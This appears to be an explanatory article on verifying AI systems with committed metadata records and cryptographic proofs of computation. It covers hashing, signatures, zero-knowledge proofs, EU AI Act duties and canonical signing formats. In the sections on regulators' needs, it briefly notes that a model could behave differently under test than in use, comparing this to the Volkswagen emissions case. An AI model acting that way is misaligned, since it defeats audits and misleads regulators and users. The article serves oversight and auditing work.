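# Verifying AI systems: proofs of computation and committed metadata

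## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system

Cryptographic verification of an AI system means checking a claim about the system against mathematical evidence, without relying on the word of the company that runs it. The claim may concern how much computation went into training, which model answered a customer's question, or how well the model scored on a test. The prover, usually the model's provider, makes the claim and supplies the evidence. The verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or a customer, checks it.

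A committed record is documentation that the provider has fixed so that any later change can be detected. A proof of computation is a certificate that a stated calculation, such as a training step or the production of one answer, was done correctly. The two are easy to confuse because the verifier checks each with a short test that gives a yes-or-no result.

### Who asks, and why the provider keeps the model to itself

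Customers have the most immediate reason to ask for evidence, because they send a question to the provider's servers and see only the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists deviations that could go unnoticed as a result. A provider may serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a heavily quantized one, whose numbers are rounded off to save money. A fine-tuning service, which adapts a model to a customer's own data, may skip part of that data. A developer may leave out a privacy step that it declared. Customers would struggle to notice, because differences in quality between two versions of a model can be hard to detect by hand, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025).

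Regulators ask for evidence about AI systems because laws such as the EU's AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to show that they comply. Documents and test results from the company provide some of this evidence, but Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a machine-learning system could behave differently under test than in use, as the software in Volkswagen's cars was found to do in the 2015 emissions scandal.

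An auditor who had a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and its training data could rerun any computation in doubt. Providers refuse to share them, partly because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so handing over the weights means handing over the product. Scaramuzza and colleagues add that inspecting a model's parameters may expose personal data, and that disclosing training data often conflicts with data-protection law and with contracts. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical standoff in which an auditor wants to check, on data of the auditor's choosing, whether the model an insurance company uses to approve or deny claims is accurate, but the insurer will not show the model to anyone.

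### An example record

For example, a provider might sell access to a model called M. On release day, it publishes a metadata record, which is a structured description of the model with six fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model name | M |
| Weights digest | a 64-character fingerprint of the file that holds M's weights |
| Dataset digest | a fingerprint of the same length for the training data |
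| Training compute | 8×10^24 operations |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.912 |
| Date | the day on which the provider issues the record |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the training run used. The accuracy figure means that M correctly answered 91.2 per cent of the questions in a fixed public test.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) contains a template for this sort of record, written for software that predicts cancer risk. It includes a name, a version number, a timestamp and fingerprints of both the software and the model inside it. The template identifies the training data only by a name and a serial number. Editing the data would change the dataset digest in M's record but not this name or serial number.

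### The cryptographic tools

The fingerprints come from a hash function, which takes a message of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, even for a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. The SHA-256 digest of "abc" begins ba7816bf, according to *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*. Changing one letter gives a digest with no visible relation to the first.

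NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists three properties that an approved hash function should have, and each prevents a different attack on M's record. Preimage resistance means that nobody can find a message that produces a given digest. Second-preimage resistance stops an outsider who holds the record from constructing a different record with the same digest. Collision resistance stops the provider from preparing two records in advance that share a digest, one with 8×10^24 operations and one with 3×10^25, and later showing whichever one suits the provider. Collisions are easier to find than preimages or second preimages because the attacker can choose both messages. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions and 256 bits against preimages, which correspond to roughly 2^128 and 2^256 attempts, both far more than anyone could make.

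A digest identifies a message but not its author. A digital signature provides evidence of who wrote it. The provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the record with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. The usual security requirement, as Balan and colleagues describe it, is that an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. A valid signature on M's record therefore ties the record to whoever controls the secret key. A certificate from a trusted authority normally establishes that this key belongs to the provider.

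If the provider hashed its whole training set at once, an auditor would need the entire set to recompute the digest, even to check a single document. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a dataset of four documents, the provider hashes each document, hashes the four digests in pairs, and hashes the two results together into a single digest, the root. To show that the third document belongs to the set, the provider gives the auditor that document, the digest of the fourth, and the combined digest of the first two. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one digest, so for about a million documents the auditor needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

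*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training runs, applies Merkle trees to AI models. The model's owner publishes the roots of the starting model and of the training data on a blockchain, and stores the files elsewhere. The protocol also includes each element's position in its hash, so the root fixes the order of the data as well as its content. The dataset digest in M's record is a root of this kind.

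A commitment, which generalises the idea, is a short value that fixes some data without necessarily revealing them. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random number that the committing party keeps. The scheme must be binding, meaning that nobody can open the same com to two different messages, and hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m.

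A plain digest meets the first requirement but can fail the second. If the provider wanted to keep M's accuracy secret for now and published only its SHA-256 digest, anyone could hash all 1,001 values from 0.000 to 1.000 and see which one matched. The random number prevents this. A common construction hashes m and ρ together, so someone who does not know ρ cannot test guesses against the digest. To open the commitment, the provider reveals both m and ρ. Nobody can guess a file as large as the weights, so their plain digest serves as a weights commitment, though someone with a stolen copy could use the digest to confirm that the copy is genuine.

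A party that commits to a message before an event shows that the message did not depend on what the event revealed. In the insurer's case, the commitment prevents the company from switching models undetected after the audit, because every later check refers to the same commitment.

To show something about the committed data without opening the commitment, the provider needs a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof concerns a relation, an exact condition that must hold between public and private values. Suppose a customer sends M a question x and receives the answer y. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the core condition as f_θ(x) − y = 0, meaning that the model f with weights θ, run on x, gives exactly y. The full relation for M also requires that θ hash to the published weights digest. The question, answer and digest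 are public, while the weights are the private part, which cryptographers call the witness.

The proof system must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept a false claim. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and specialists call these arguments instead of proofs. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the customer learns that M's weights produced y and nothing else about them.

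Soundness needs one refinement, as an example from Balan and colleagues shows. There are twice as many 257-bit messages as SHA-256 digests, so two of those messages must share a digest. Anyone can therefore prove that such a pair exists without knowing one. The claim about M has the same problem if it says only that suitable weights exist. There are far more possible weights files than digests, so almost certainly some file has the published digest and produces y, even if the provider never ran it. Proof systems for auditing therefore aim at knowledge soundness, which means that a verifier who accepts can conclude that the prover holds suitable weights. Since the digest is binding, the prover can hold only one such file.

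A non-interactive proof is a single file that anyone can check without contacting the prover. Checking takes milliseconds to seconds, according to Xia and colleagues, but producing the proof takes far more computation.

### A claim about a record and a claim about a computation

M's record gives a figure of 8×10^24 operations. The provider puts the record into an agreed sequence of bytes, hashes it, signs it and enters it in a transparency log, an append-only list whose history others can check for tampering. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), an internet standard for such logs, compares this step to notarisation. The log's operator checks that the statement meets its entry policy, adds it, and issues a receipt, which is signed evidence of the entry. A year later an auditor checks the hash, the signature and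 the receipt, and finds all three in order. The auditor now knows that the provider signed the figure of 8×10^24 on that date and has not altered it since.

Now suppose that the run really took 3×10^25 operations. The provider could still write 8×10^24, then hash, sign and log the record in the same way. Every check would succeed, because no step in the procedure examines the training run. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for documenting the decisions of AI systems, lists among its limits that the holder of a valid key can sign a well-formed false report. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for signed credentials such as driving licences and degree certificates, likewise states that a successful check does not imply the truth of the claims inside. The provider could not, however, deny having made the statement, so if investigators later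 found the higher figure, they could hold the false one against it.

A proof of computation would concern the run itself. For training, the relation would require that running the declared procedure on the data behind the dataset digest produces the weights behind the weights digest. The operation count follows from the procedure. A provider whose real run took 3×10^25 operations could not prove the shorter run unless it also had one that produced M's exact weights. For the accuracy figure, the relation would require that running M on every test question and applying the marking rule gives 0.912. For a single answer, the relation is the condition on x, y and the weights already described.

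The distinction is easiest to miss with single answers, because a log of questions and answers looks like evidence that the model ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) discusses a blockchain entry with the claim that model X received input Y and returned Z. The chain protects the entry from later changes, which the paper calls "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". The entry doesn't show whether X ever ran on Y. Proving that it did requires a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation, which is a signed statement from a protected area of a chip about the software running in it.

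A proof of computation does not show when a training run took place, because the proof is equally valid whenever the provider makes it and the arithmetic of the run does not depend on the date. For evidence of the date, the auditor has to use the log, which at least shows that the record existed by the time it was entered.

Both kinds of evidence identify M by the same 64-character digest of its weights. The record lists this digest with the model's name, compute figure and accuracy. A proof of computation includes it as a public value and holds only for the weights that match it, so a valid proof for a different digest is about a different model.

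## Turning a regulator's question into a checkable claim

An auditor usually starts with a question in ordinary words, such as how much computing power went into a model. Software that checks a hash, a signature or a proof cannot work with such a question, so somebody first has to rewrite it as a claim about a particular file, key, date or procedure. The claim has to match the question, because a proof of the wrong claim still passes its check.

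The table rewrites six common questions for M, the example model.

| The auditor's question | The exact claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has this document changed? | The file in the auditor's hands has the digest that the provider logged on release day. | Committed record |
| Who said what, and when? | The signature on the record matches the provider's public key, and the receipt shows that the log held the record on a given date. | Committed record |
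| Which model answered this request? | The weights behind M's published digest, run on question x, give answer y. | Proof of computation |
| How much compute and which data went into training? | The declared procedure, run on the data behind the dataset digest, gives M's weights and takes 8×10^24 operations. | Committed record for what the provider declared; proof of computation for whether it is true |
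| Is the reported score real? | M's weights, run on every question in a named test file and marked by a named rule, score 0.912. | Proof of computation |
| Will the system behave this way in use? | None that covers the whole question | Neither |

### Choosing the claim

A matching digest shows only that a document has not changed since the provider logged it. If the provider logged M's documentation on release day, a match a year later rules out any edit in between. But if it logged the documentation only after a complaint arrived, the same check passes for a file written the week before. Documentation also changes for good reasons, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep theirs up to date. The auditor then needs to know which version was current on the day in dispute, which a log of every version can show.

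A valid signature identifies the company but not the employee who used its key. The wording of the signed record matters too. "Training compute: 8×10^24 operations" is ambiguous unless the record also gives the counting rule, because a provider could count only the final run or include the experiments that led up to it.

Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's question before the model processes it, and many models pick each next word partly at random. The claim that M gave answer y is therefore exact only if it also specifies those instructions and the random values, which the customer never sees. Even then, the claim covers only one answer. A provider could prove it used M for one question and send the next to a cheaper model.

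The compute claim also has to specify the starting weights. Training usually begins from random numbers, but it can also begin from a model that somebody has already trained. A provider could take a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, train it for another 10^22, and give a valid proof of only the second run. If the starting weights come from an earlier run, the auditor needs evidence about that run too.

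Questions about data are often about absence, as when a publisher wants to know that the provider did not train on its books. A Merkle tree gives short evidence that a document is in a dataset, but the simple tree in the earlier example gives no equally short evidence that a document is missing. The answer also depends on what the auditor compares the data with. Baumann (2025) points out in *zkML in support of regulatory compliance for AI systems* that proving a dataset has no overlap with copyrighted material requires somebody to define what counts as copyrighted and build a comprehensive reference set.

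A proof of M's score does not show whether M saw the test questions during training. If it did, the score of 0.912 partly measures memorization. The auditor could also ask for a proof that no test question appears in the training data, though that check would miss reworded questions.

A proof of this kind covers only particular inputs, so it cannot show how M will behave in use, when customers will type things that nobody has thought of. The auditor can get evidence that the model now answering customers is the one the provider tested. That rules out a swap after the test, but not a repeat of the Volkswagen case, because the same weights can respond differently to questions that look like a test. To check for that, the auditor has to use unannounced tests and logs of real use.

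### What the AI Act makes providers write down

How much a regulator needs cryptography depends on what it can obtain by law. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which serve many tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people from biometric data or control the safety of a product. The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the law firm Mishcon de Reya keep their own copies.

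M is a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required its provider to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for such models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the number and origin of the data points, the energy use, and the computational resources, for example as a count of floating point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). Article 53 also requires evaluation results.

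These rules have counterparts for the compute figure, accuracy and date in M's record, but not for the two digests. The provider has to describe the training data but doesn't have to fingerprint it, and no item on the list ties the documentation to a particular weights file. If the provider later retrains M and keeps the name, an auditor may be unable to tell which version the documentation describes.

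The compute figure has the largest legal consequences. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating point operations. At 8×10^24, M falls just below the threshold. At 3×10^25, the true figure in the earlier example of a false record, the provider would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks and document its evaluation strategy and any adversarial testing in detail. A provider near the threshold therefore has a reason to understate its compute, although the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

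Article 53(5) lets the Commission set further rules for how providers measure and calculate compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". A proof about training compute would also need such a rule, because the relation it proves has to contain a formula for the count.

Providers of high-risk systems must document and log more. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV sets out its contents, including computational resources, the provenance of training data, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 does not require the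 provider to hash or sign these logs, but technical standards for tamper-evident logging can fill that gap.

Article 18 obliges the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. If the provider stores the file on its own server but logs a digest of it in the first year, an inspector in the ninth year could check that nobody had edited the file since.

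None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so an auditor who asks for Article 12 logs today has no right to them under the Act. The duties would have started on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems that reach the market before these dates are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

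### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine for a provider of such a model is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

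Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the information under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in a model that has systemic-risk status. By understating M's compute, the provider would therefore also make it harder for the office to open a systemic-risk evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, defines the access that the European Commission may request. This access covers application programming interfaces (APIs, through which software sends questions to the model), source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it may set minimum connection speeds. It can also appoint outside experts, after examining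 their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

Under one clause, the Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' access. A provider that records every question and answer in an append-only log would then have to leave the evaluation out, so a gap in the log is not always a sign of tampering.

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office new inspection powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can copy the company's records, order it to retain data and enter its business premises, but only those inside the EU.

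In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a notice on its help site, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with providers and use its formal powers only when those dialogues are not enough.

### Does a regulator with the weights need a proof?

For checking test scores and behaviour under new tests, M's weights serve the Commission better than a cryptographic proof would. The Commission can demand the weights, load them onto its own machines, run the public test and see whether M scores 0.912. It can also try questions that the provider never sees. A proof of inference does not allow this, because the provider has to run the model on a question to prove the answer.

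Suppose a customer complains in October about an answer from March. The provider chooses which weights file to hand over, and access to the hosting infrastructure shows only which model runs there in October. If the provider logged M's weights digest before March, the Commission can check that it has received the file the provider called M at the time. If the provider also kept the added instructions and the random values, the Commission can rerun the customer's question and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. In this case the regulator needs the commitment, which takes the provider one hash to compute, but can manage without the proof.

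Training compute is harder to check, because a weights file does not show how many operations produced it. Repeating a run of 8×10^24 operations would take about 93 days on a machine that sustains 10^18 operations per second, and would require all the training data. With a proof of training, the Commission would not have to repeat the run, but the provider would need far more computation than the original run used. The AI Office would more likely use Article 91 to ask for records of chip and electricity use, and compare them with the declared figure.

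Most people with an interest in M have no such powers. For example, a firm that builds a diagnostic tool for hospitals on top of M is entitled under Article 53(1)(b) to information from M's provider, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The minimum contents in Annex XII include M's architecture, its input and output formats and the origin of its training data, but no compute figure, test scores or weights digest. The Digital Omnibus helps the firm somewhat by requiring a high-risk provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the high-risk provider needs. The firm could use that agreement to ask for proofs that the model behind the API is still the version it tested.

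Regulators outside the EU cannot use Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, and the Commission must keep what it learns from providers confidential. Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if it produced portable compliance information. A non-interactive proof is portable because a regulator in Tokyo can run the same check as one in Brussels without seeing the model's weights. The Tokyo regulator would still need to agree that the proven claim answers a question in its own law.

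Providers also have reason to prefer proofs, because proofs help protect trade secrets. The implementing regulation relies on people to keep those secrets. Experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must withhold business secrets from most readers of its files. But when a company under investigation asks to see the file, a limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents, including those that other companies supplied, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on. A provider worried about leaks would have less to fear if the file contained a proof and no weights, though the Commission may still insist on the weights.

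Proofs are even more useful when somebody has to check a system continuously. An evaluation under Article 92 covers a limited period and takes skilled staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as smaller, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Software can check proofs without adding to that workload, and a sample is enough. Suppose the provider commits to every answer as it gives it, and the auditor later picks 100 at random and asks for a proof of each. If a cheaper model produced 5 per cent of the answers, the chance that all 100 came from M is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The implementing regulation already provides for the Commission to receive information in near real time through APIs, but ordinary log entries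 would contain only the provider's own statements.

### How the law treats each kind of evidence

EU law already gives formal weight to one part of a committed record, the signature. Under the implementing regulation, documents that a provider sends digitally to the Commission must carry a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received, but it must give the sender a chance to fix the problem.

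The regulation does not require a digest, a log entry or a receipt, but these would help a provider show that a document existed before the investigation. A signature made for the submission does not prove that. These records can also help the Commission, which has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Investigative steps can extend this to ten years, and a pending court case can extend it further. If the provider signed and logged a false compute figure on release day, that record remains available as evidence for the whole period.

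The Act's provisions on documentation, logging and evaluation neither require proofs of computation nor list them as an accepted way to show compliance. A provider could still submit one. Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs, and a company facing preliminary findings may reply with supporting evidence. The Commission would then have to judge for itself what the proof established.

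For high-risk systems, a harmonised standard that specified acceptable relations and proof systems could give proofs of computation a legal effect that they lack on their own. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Baumann, a law student at the University of Neuchâtel, wrote in May 2025 that courts and regulators still needed standards for what counts as a valid zero-knowledge proof, and expected that lawyers, technologists and standards bodies would have to write them together. Under the Act as it stands, M's provider could attach a proof of training to its Annex XI documentation but could not submit the proof instead of the documentation.

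## Making a metadata commitment

The provider commits to M's six fields in seven steps. It decides on the fields and their types, adds a random value if outsiders could guess the contents, puts the record in canonical form, hashes the result, signs it, registers it in a transparency log and keeps the receipt. A mistake in the field types or the canonical form can go unnoticed for years, until a genuine record fails its check or two different records share a digest.

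### Choosing the fields

Each field needs a name, a data type and a rule for filling it in. The record of a real model would also identify the rule for counting operations, give a digest of the test file used to calculate the accuracy score, and include a version number for the list of fields. An inspector who opens the record years later can use the version number to look up the rules that applied when the provider wrote it. Dates need a single format because 03/02/26 means 3 February in Paris and 2 March in New York.

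The provider should also decide who signs which field. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this digest), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and claims about properties, such as a test score. Each claim is made "as attested by identity A", and A need not be the provider. If an outside laboratory ran M's benchmark, it could sign the accuracy figure in a separate record that refers to the same weights digest. An auditor could then hold a second party responsible for the score.

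### One record, one sequence of bytes

JSON, the text format most web software uses to exchange structured data, lets the same record be written in many ways. A program may put the date before the name, add line breaks, or write 0.912 as 9.12e-1. Each of these changes the digest but not the content. An auditor who exported M's record from a database and hashed it would probably get a mismatch, even if nobody had tampered with the record.

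Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out rules that give each record a single byte sequence. The document is also known as RFC 8785. It belongs to the same numbered series as the internet standards, but it is informational and has not been through the standards process. Under its rules, M's record becomes one line of 280 bytes, shown here with both digests shortened:

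```
{"benchmark_accuracy":0.912,"dataset_digest":"5be1…","date":"2026-02-03","model_name":"M","training_compute":"8000000000000000000000000","weights_digest":"c07d…"}
```

The scheme sorts the fields by name and removes all white space between elements. The sort compares the numeric codes of the characters and ignores language settings, so a name that starts with a capital letter comes before every lower-case one. The scheme also sorts the fields of nested records in this way, but it keeps lists in their original order, since that order may matter. It leaves text unchanged except for adding a backslash to the few characters that need one, such as quotation marks. Unicode can represent é either as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and the scheme does not convert one form to the other, so a provider with an accented name has to use the same form every time.

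No field name may appear twice, because some JSON programs keep the first value of a duplicated field and others keep the last. If duplicates were allowed, a signed file could list M's training compute as both 8×10^24 and 3×10^25, and the regulator's software might display one figure while a customer's displayed the other. A conforming program must also stop with an error if a value is infinite or "not a number", either of which a failed benchmark run can easily produce.

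### What happens to the compute figure

The example line stores the compute figure as text, in quotation marks. If the provider stored it as a number, some figures that were written differently would have the same canonical form.

| Value in the original file | Value in canonical form |
|---|---|
| 8000000000000000000000000 | 8e+24 |
| 8e24 | 8e+24 |
| 8000000000000000000000001 | 8e+24 |
| 8000000000000001000000000 | 8.000000000000001e+24 |
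| "8000000000000000000000001" (text) | "8000000000000000000000001" |

The scheme works as intended in the first two rows, where two spellings of the same number become the same bytes, though they would hash differently as raw text. The third row is a different number, but it also becomes those bytes.

This happens because JSON software usually reads numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which have 53 binary digits of precision. Near 8×10^24, neighbouring values are 2^30 (1,073,741,824) apart. Every whole number from about 671 million below 8×10^24 to about 403 million above it rounds to the same value, so all of them have the same canonical form and digest. Rundgren and colleagues require numbers to fit the 64-bit type, but a typical parser silently rounds those that don't, so the canonicalizer receives only the rounded value.

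The loss of precision is harmless for the compute figure, because a billion operations is about one part in 10^16 of M's total and no legal threshold depends on a difference that small. The loss matters more for random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices, because these are often 64-bit integers. The canonicalizer turns the seed 9223372036854775807 into 9223372036854776000. An auditor who reran a disputed answer with the seed from the canonical record could get different words and wrongly conclude that the provider had swapped the model.

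Whole numbers up to 9,007,199,254,740,991 are safe. For anything larger, Rundgren and colleagues advise storing the number as text, which the scheme does not change. The provider then loses the benefit of the first two rows, since "8e24" and "8000000000000000000000000" are different text. The field's definition therefore has to specify one spelling, for example plain decimal digits with no leading zeros and no exponent. The software also must not reformat the text. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a parser that converts text into native types as it reads turns "055" into "55" and adds milliseconds to a timestamp, and either change breaks the signature.

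### Binary records and signed envelopes

CBOR, a binary counterpart of JSON, avoids the rounding problem because it has a separate integer type that can hold numbers of any length. It can therefore distinguish 8×10^24 from the next whole number, using 11 bytes plus a short prefix for each. Its deterministic encoding requires the shortest form for every number and length, and sorts field names by their encoded bytes. The provider still has to decide whether to encode a round figure as an integer or a floating-point number, because the two encodings differ. People also need a tool to read a CBOR file, which is a drawback for documentation that lawyers and inspectors will open.

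Another approach is to sign the exact bytes of the file and never reconstruct them. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) works this way. The signer does not sign the record alone but a longer string, which Sigstore's *package dsse* defines as the label DSSEv1, the length of the type, the type, the length of the record and the record, with spaces between them. For M's record the string would begin:

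```
DSSEv1 41 application/vnd.example.model-record+json 280 {"benchmark_accuracy":0.912,
```

The type tells software how to interpret the bytes. Because the signature covers the type, nobody can present a signature on a model record as a signature on, say, an invoice with the same bytes. The two lengths stop an attacker from moving the boundary between type and record. The envelope may also include a key identifier, but the signature does not cover it, so a verifier can use it only as a hint about which key to try. After checking the signature, the verifier must pass on the bytes it checked rather than read the file again, because the second read could return different bytes.

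With an envelope, the verifier doesn't have to canonicalize the record, which removes a source of bugs. But the provider has to keep the original bytes, because it can't rebuild the signed file from a database entry as it could with a canonical form. M's provider can get both benefits by canonicalizing the record once, when it signs, and putting the resulting bytes in an envelope. The verifier then checks those exact bytes, and anyone who holds the same content in another format can still recompute the digest by canonicalizing it.

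### Adding a salt and hashing

If the provider publishes the record along with its digest, it can hash the 280 bytes as they are. If it wants to keep the record private for now, it has to consider whether an outsider could guess the contents. Suppose the provider has already released the two digests inside the record with the model. An outsider would then have to guess only the accuracy, the date and the compute figure. There are 1,001 possible accuracies to three decimal places and 365 dates in a year. If providers round compute to two significant figures, there are 180 possible values between 10^24 and 10^26. An ordinary laptop can hash all of the roughly 66 million combinations within minutes.

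A salt, the random number in the commitment scheme described earlier, prevents this. The provider draws 32 random bytes and adds them to the record as a field before canonicalizing it. Each record needs its own salt. The salt has to be in the signed bytes as well as the hashed ones, because otherwise an outsider could test candidate records against a published signature and the public key until one passes. The provider must store the salt as carefully as the record, since without it nobody can later show that the record matches the digest.

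### Signing

If a company signs with a key that it keeps for years, anyone who steals the key can sign false records in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, offers an alternative called keyless signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signer logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a public key to that account. A public log called Rekor records the signature. The certificate lasts only minutes, so a stolen key is soon useless, and the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

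With this method, the certificate may contain an employee's e-mail address, which then stays in a public log. A provider that wants the company to appear as the signer instead can use a company-wide account or an automated build system. The auditor has to know in advance which identity to expect, because a valid signature from another account doesn't show that M's provider signed. Sigstore's verification command therefore takes the expected identity and identity provider as inputs.

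The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that producers sign a model as soon as training ends and again when they publish it. If they signed only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training and the altered file would still look genuine.

### How the weights enter the record

For simplicity, M's weights digest was the fingerprint of a single file, but large models come in many files. According to Red Hat, Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, recommended in 2025 that developers split weights into files of around 20 gigabytes. A 400-gigabyte model would then consist of about 20 weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes.

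*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which a signing tool hashes every file and lists the file names and digests in a manifest, which the provider signs. Customers can check any subset of files, whereas a signature over the whole collection as one block would require them to download and hash everything. The manifest also prevents anyone from mixing files from two versions. If the provider signed each file separately, an attacker could combine old weights with a new configuration file, and every signature would still pass. The tool can hash portions of very large files in parallel.

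The format wraps the manifest in three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement, a standard structure for claims about software, which ties a subject (the files and their digests) to a predicate (what the signer claims about them). A DSSE envelope holds the statement and its signature. A Sigstore bundle holds the envelope and the information needed for verification, which is the public key or certificate chain for an ordinary key, or the certificate and log entry details for keyless signing. The bundle is a separate file stored beside the weights, so it works with any model format.

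Red Hat demonstrates the effect on granite-3.2-2b-instruct, a small IBM model. The check succeeds on the signed model but fails with a signature mismatch if the configuration file is deleted, even though the weights are unchanged.

The tool can also derive a single root hash from the manifest, which other documents can use to refer to the whole model. This hash is the natural value for M's weights digest. The documentation of the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, describes the signature file's subject as a list of file names and digests, while ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a post on the project's issue tracker, describes it as the root hash. An auditor who compares M's record with the signature file should therefore check which layout the file uses.

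A root hash identifies a specific set of files, so it changes if the provider converts the weights to another file format, even if every value stays the same. M's record therefore needs an entry for each format the provider offers, and for each quantized or fine-tuned version.

The provider could put M's compute and accuracy into the predicate, so that one signature covers both the files and the claims about them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the format partly because it allows such additions, but in 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed custom fields as future work. A provider can get the same effect by including the root hash in M's record and signing the record separately. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC Catalog in the OpenSSF format since March 2025, so the format is a realistic choice for other large providers.

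C2PA, the main alternative from outside the software world, is a standard that camera makers, publishers and software companies use to attach signed histories to photographs and video. Its AI guidance extends this to models and datasets, so a model's signed history can list its training data or an earlier model as ingredients. The Coalition for Secure AI considers C2PA a workable container for the file manifest, but more than is needed for a signature alone. C2PA suits a provider that already labels the images its models generate and wants one system for both images and models.

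### Registering the record

The provider controls the date field, so it could sign a record in October and date it February. A transparency log run by someone else supplies a date outside the provider's control. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, introduced earlier as the standard for such logs, was published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It is a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the internet standards track. Registering M's record under it works as follows.

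1. The provider, as issuer, makes a signed statement. The payload is the record, and a header covered by the signature identifies the issuer and the subject, here M.
2. A client program, which may belong to the provider or to someone acting for it, authenticates itself to the log's operator and submits the statement.
3. The operator verifies the signature, traces the issuer's certificate to an authority on its trusted list, and checks that the required header fields are present.
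4. The operator applies its registration policy. One log might accept any statement with a valid signature, while another might accept only certain issuers or types of record.
5. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt.

The operator must also log its registration policy and its list of trusted authorities, and must apply the latest version. An auditor can therefore repeat the operator's checks for any entry, including an old one. This lets a regulator find out what acceptance by a particular log implied, which could be only that the signature was valid.

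Signed statements have to use COSE, the signature format that goes with CBOR. If M's provider already has a DSSE envelope, it must sign again in COSE. For large or sensitive records, Birkholz and colleagues allow the signed statement to cover a hash of the record instead of the record itself. The provider can then log a private record without showing it to the operator, but the salt is essential in that case.

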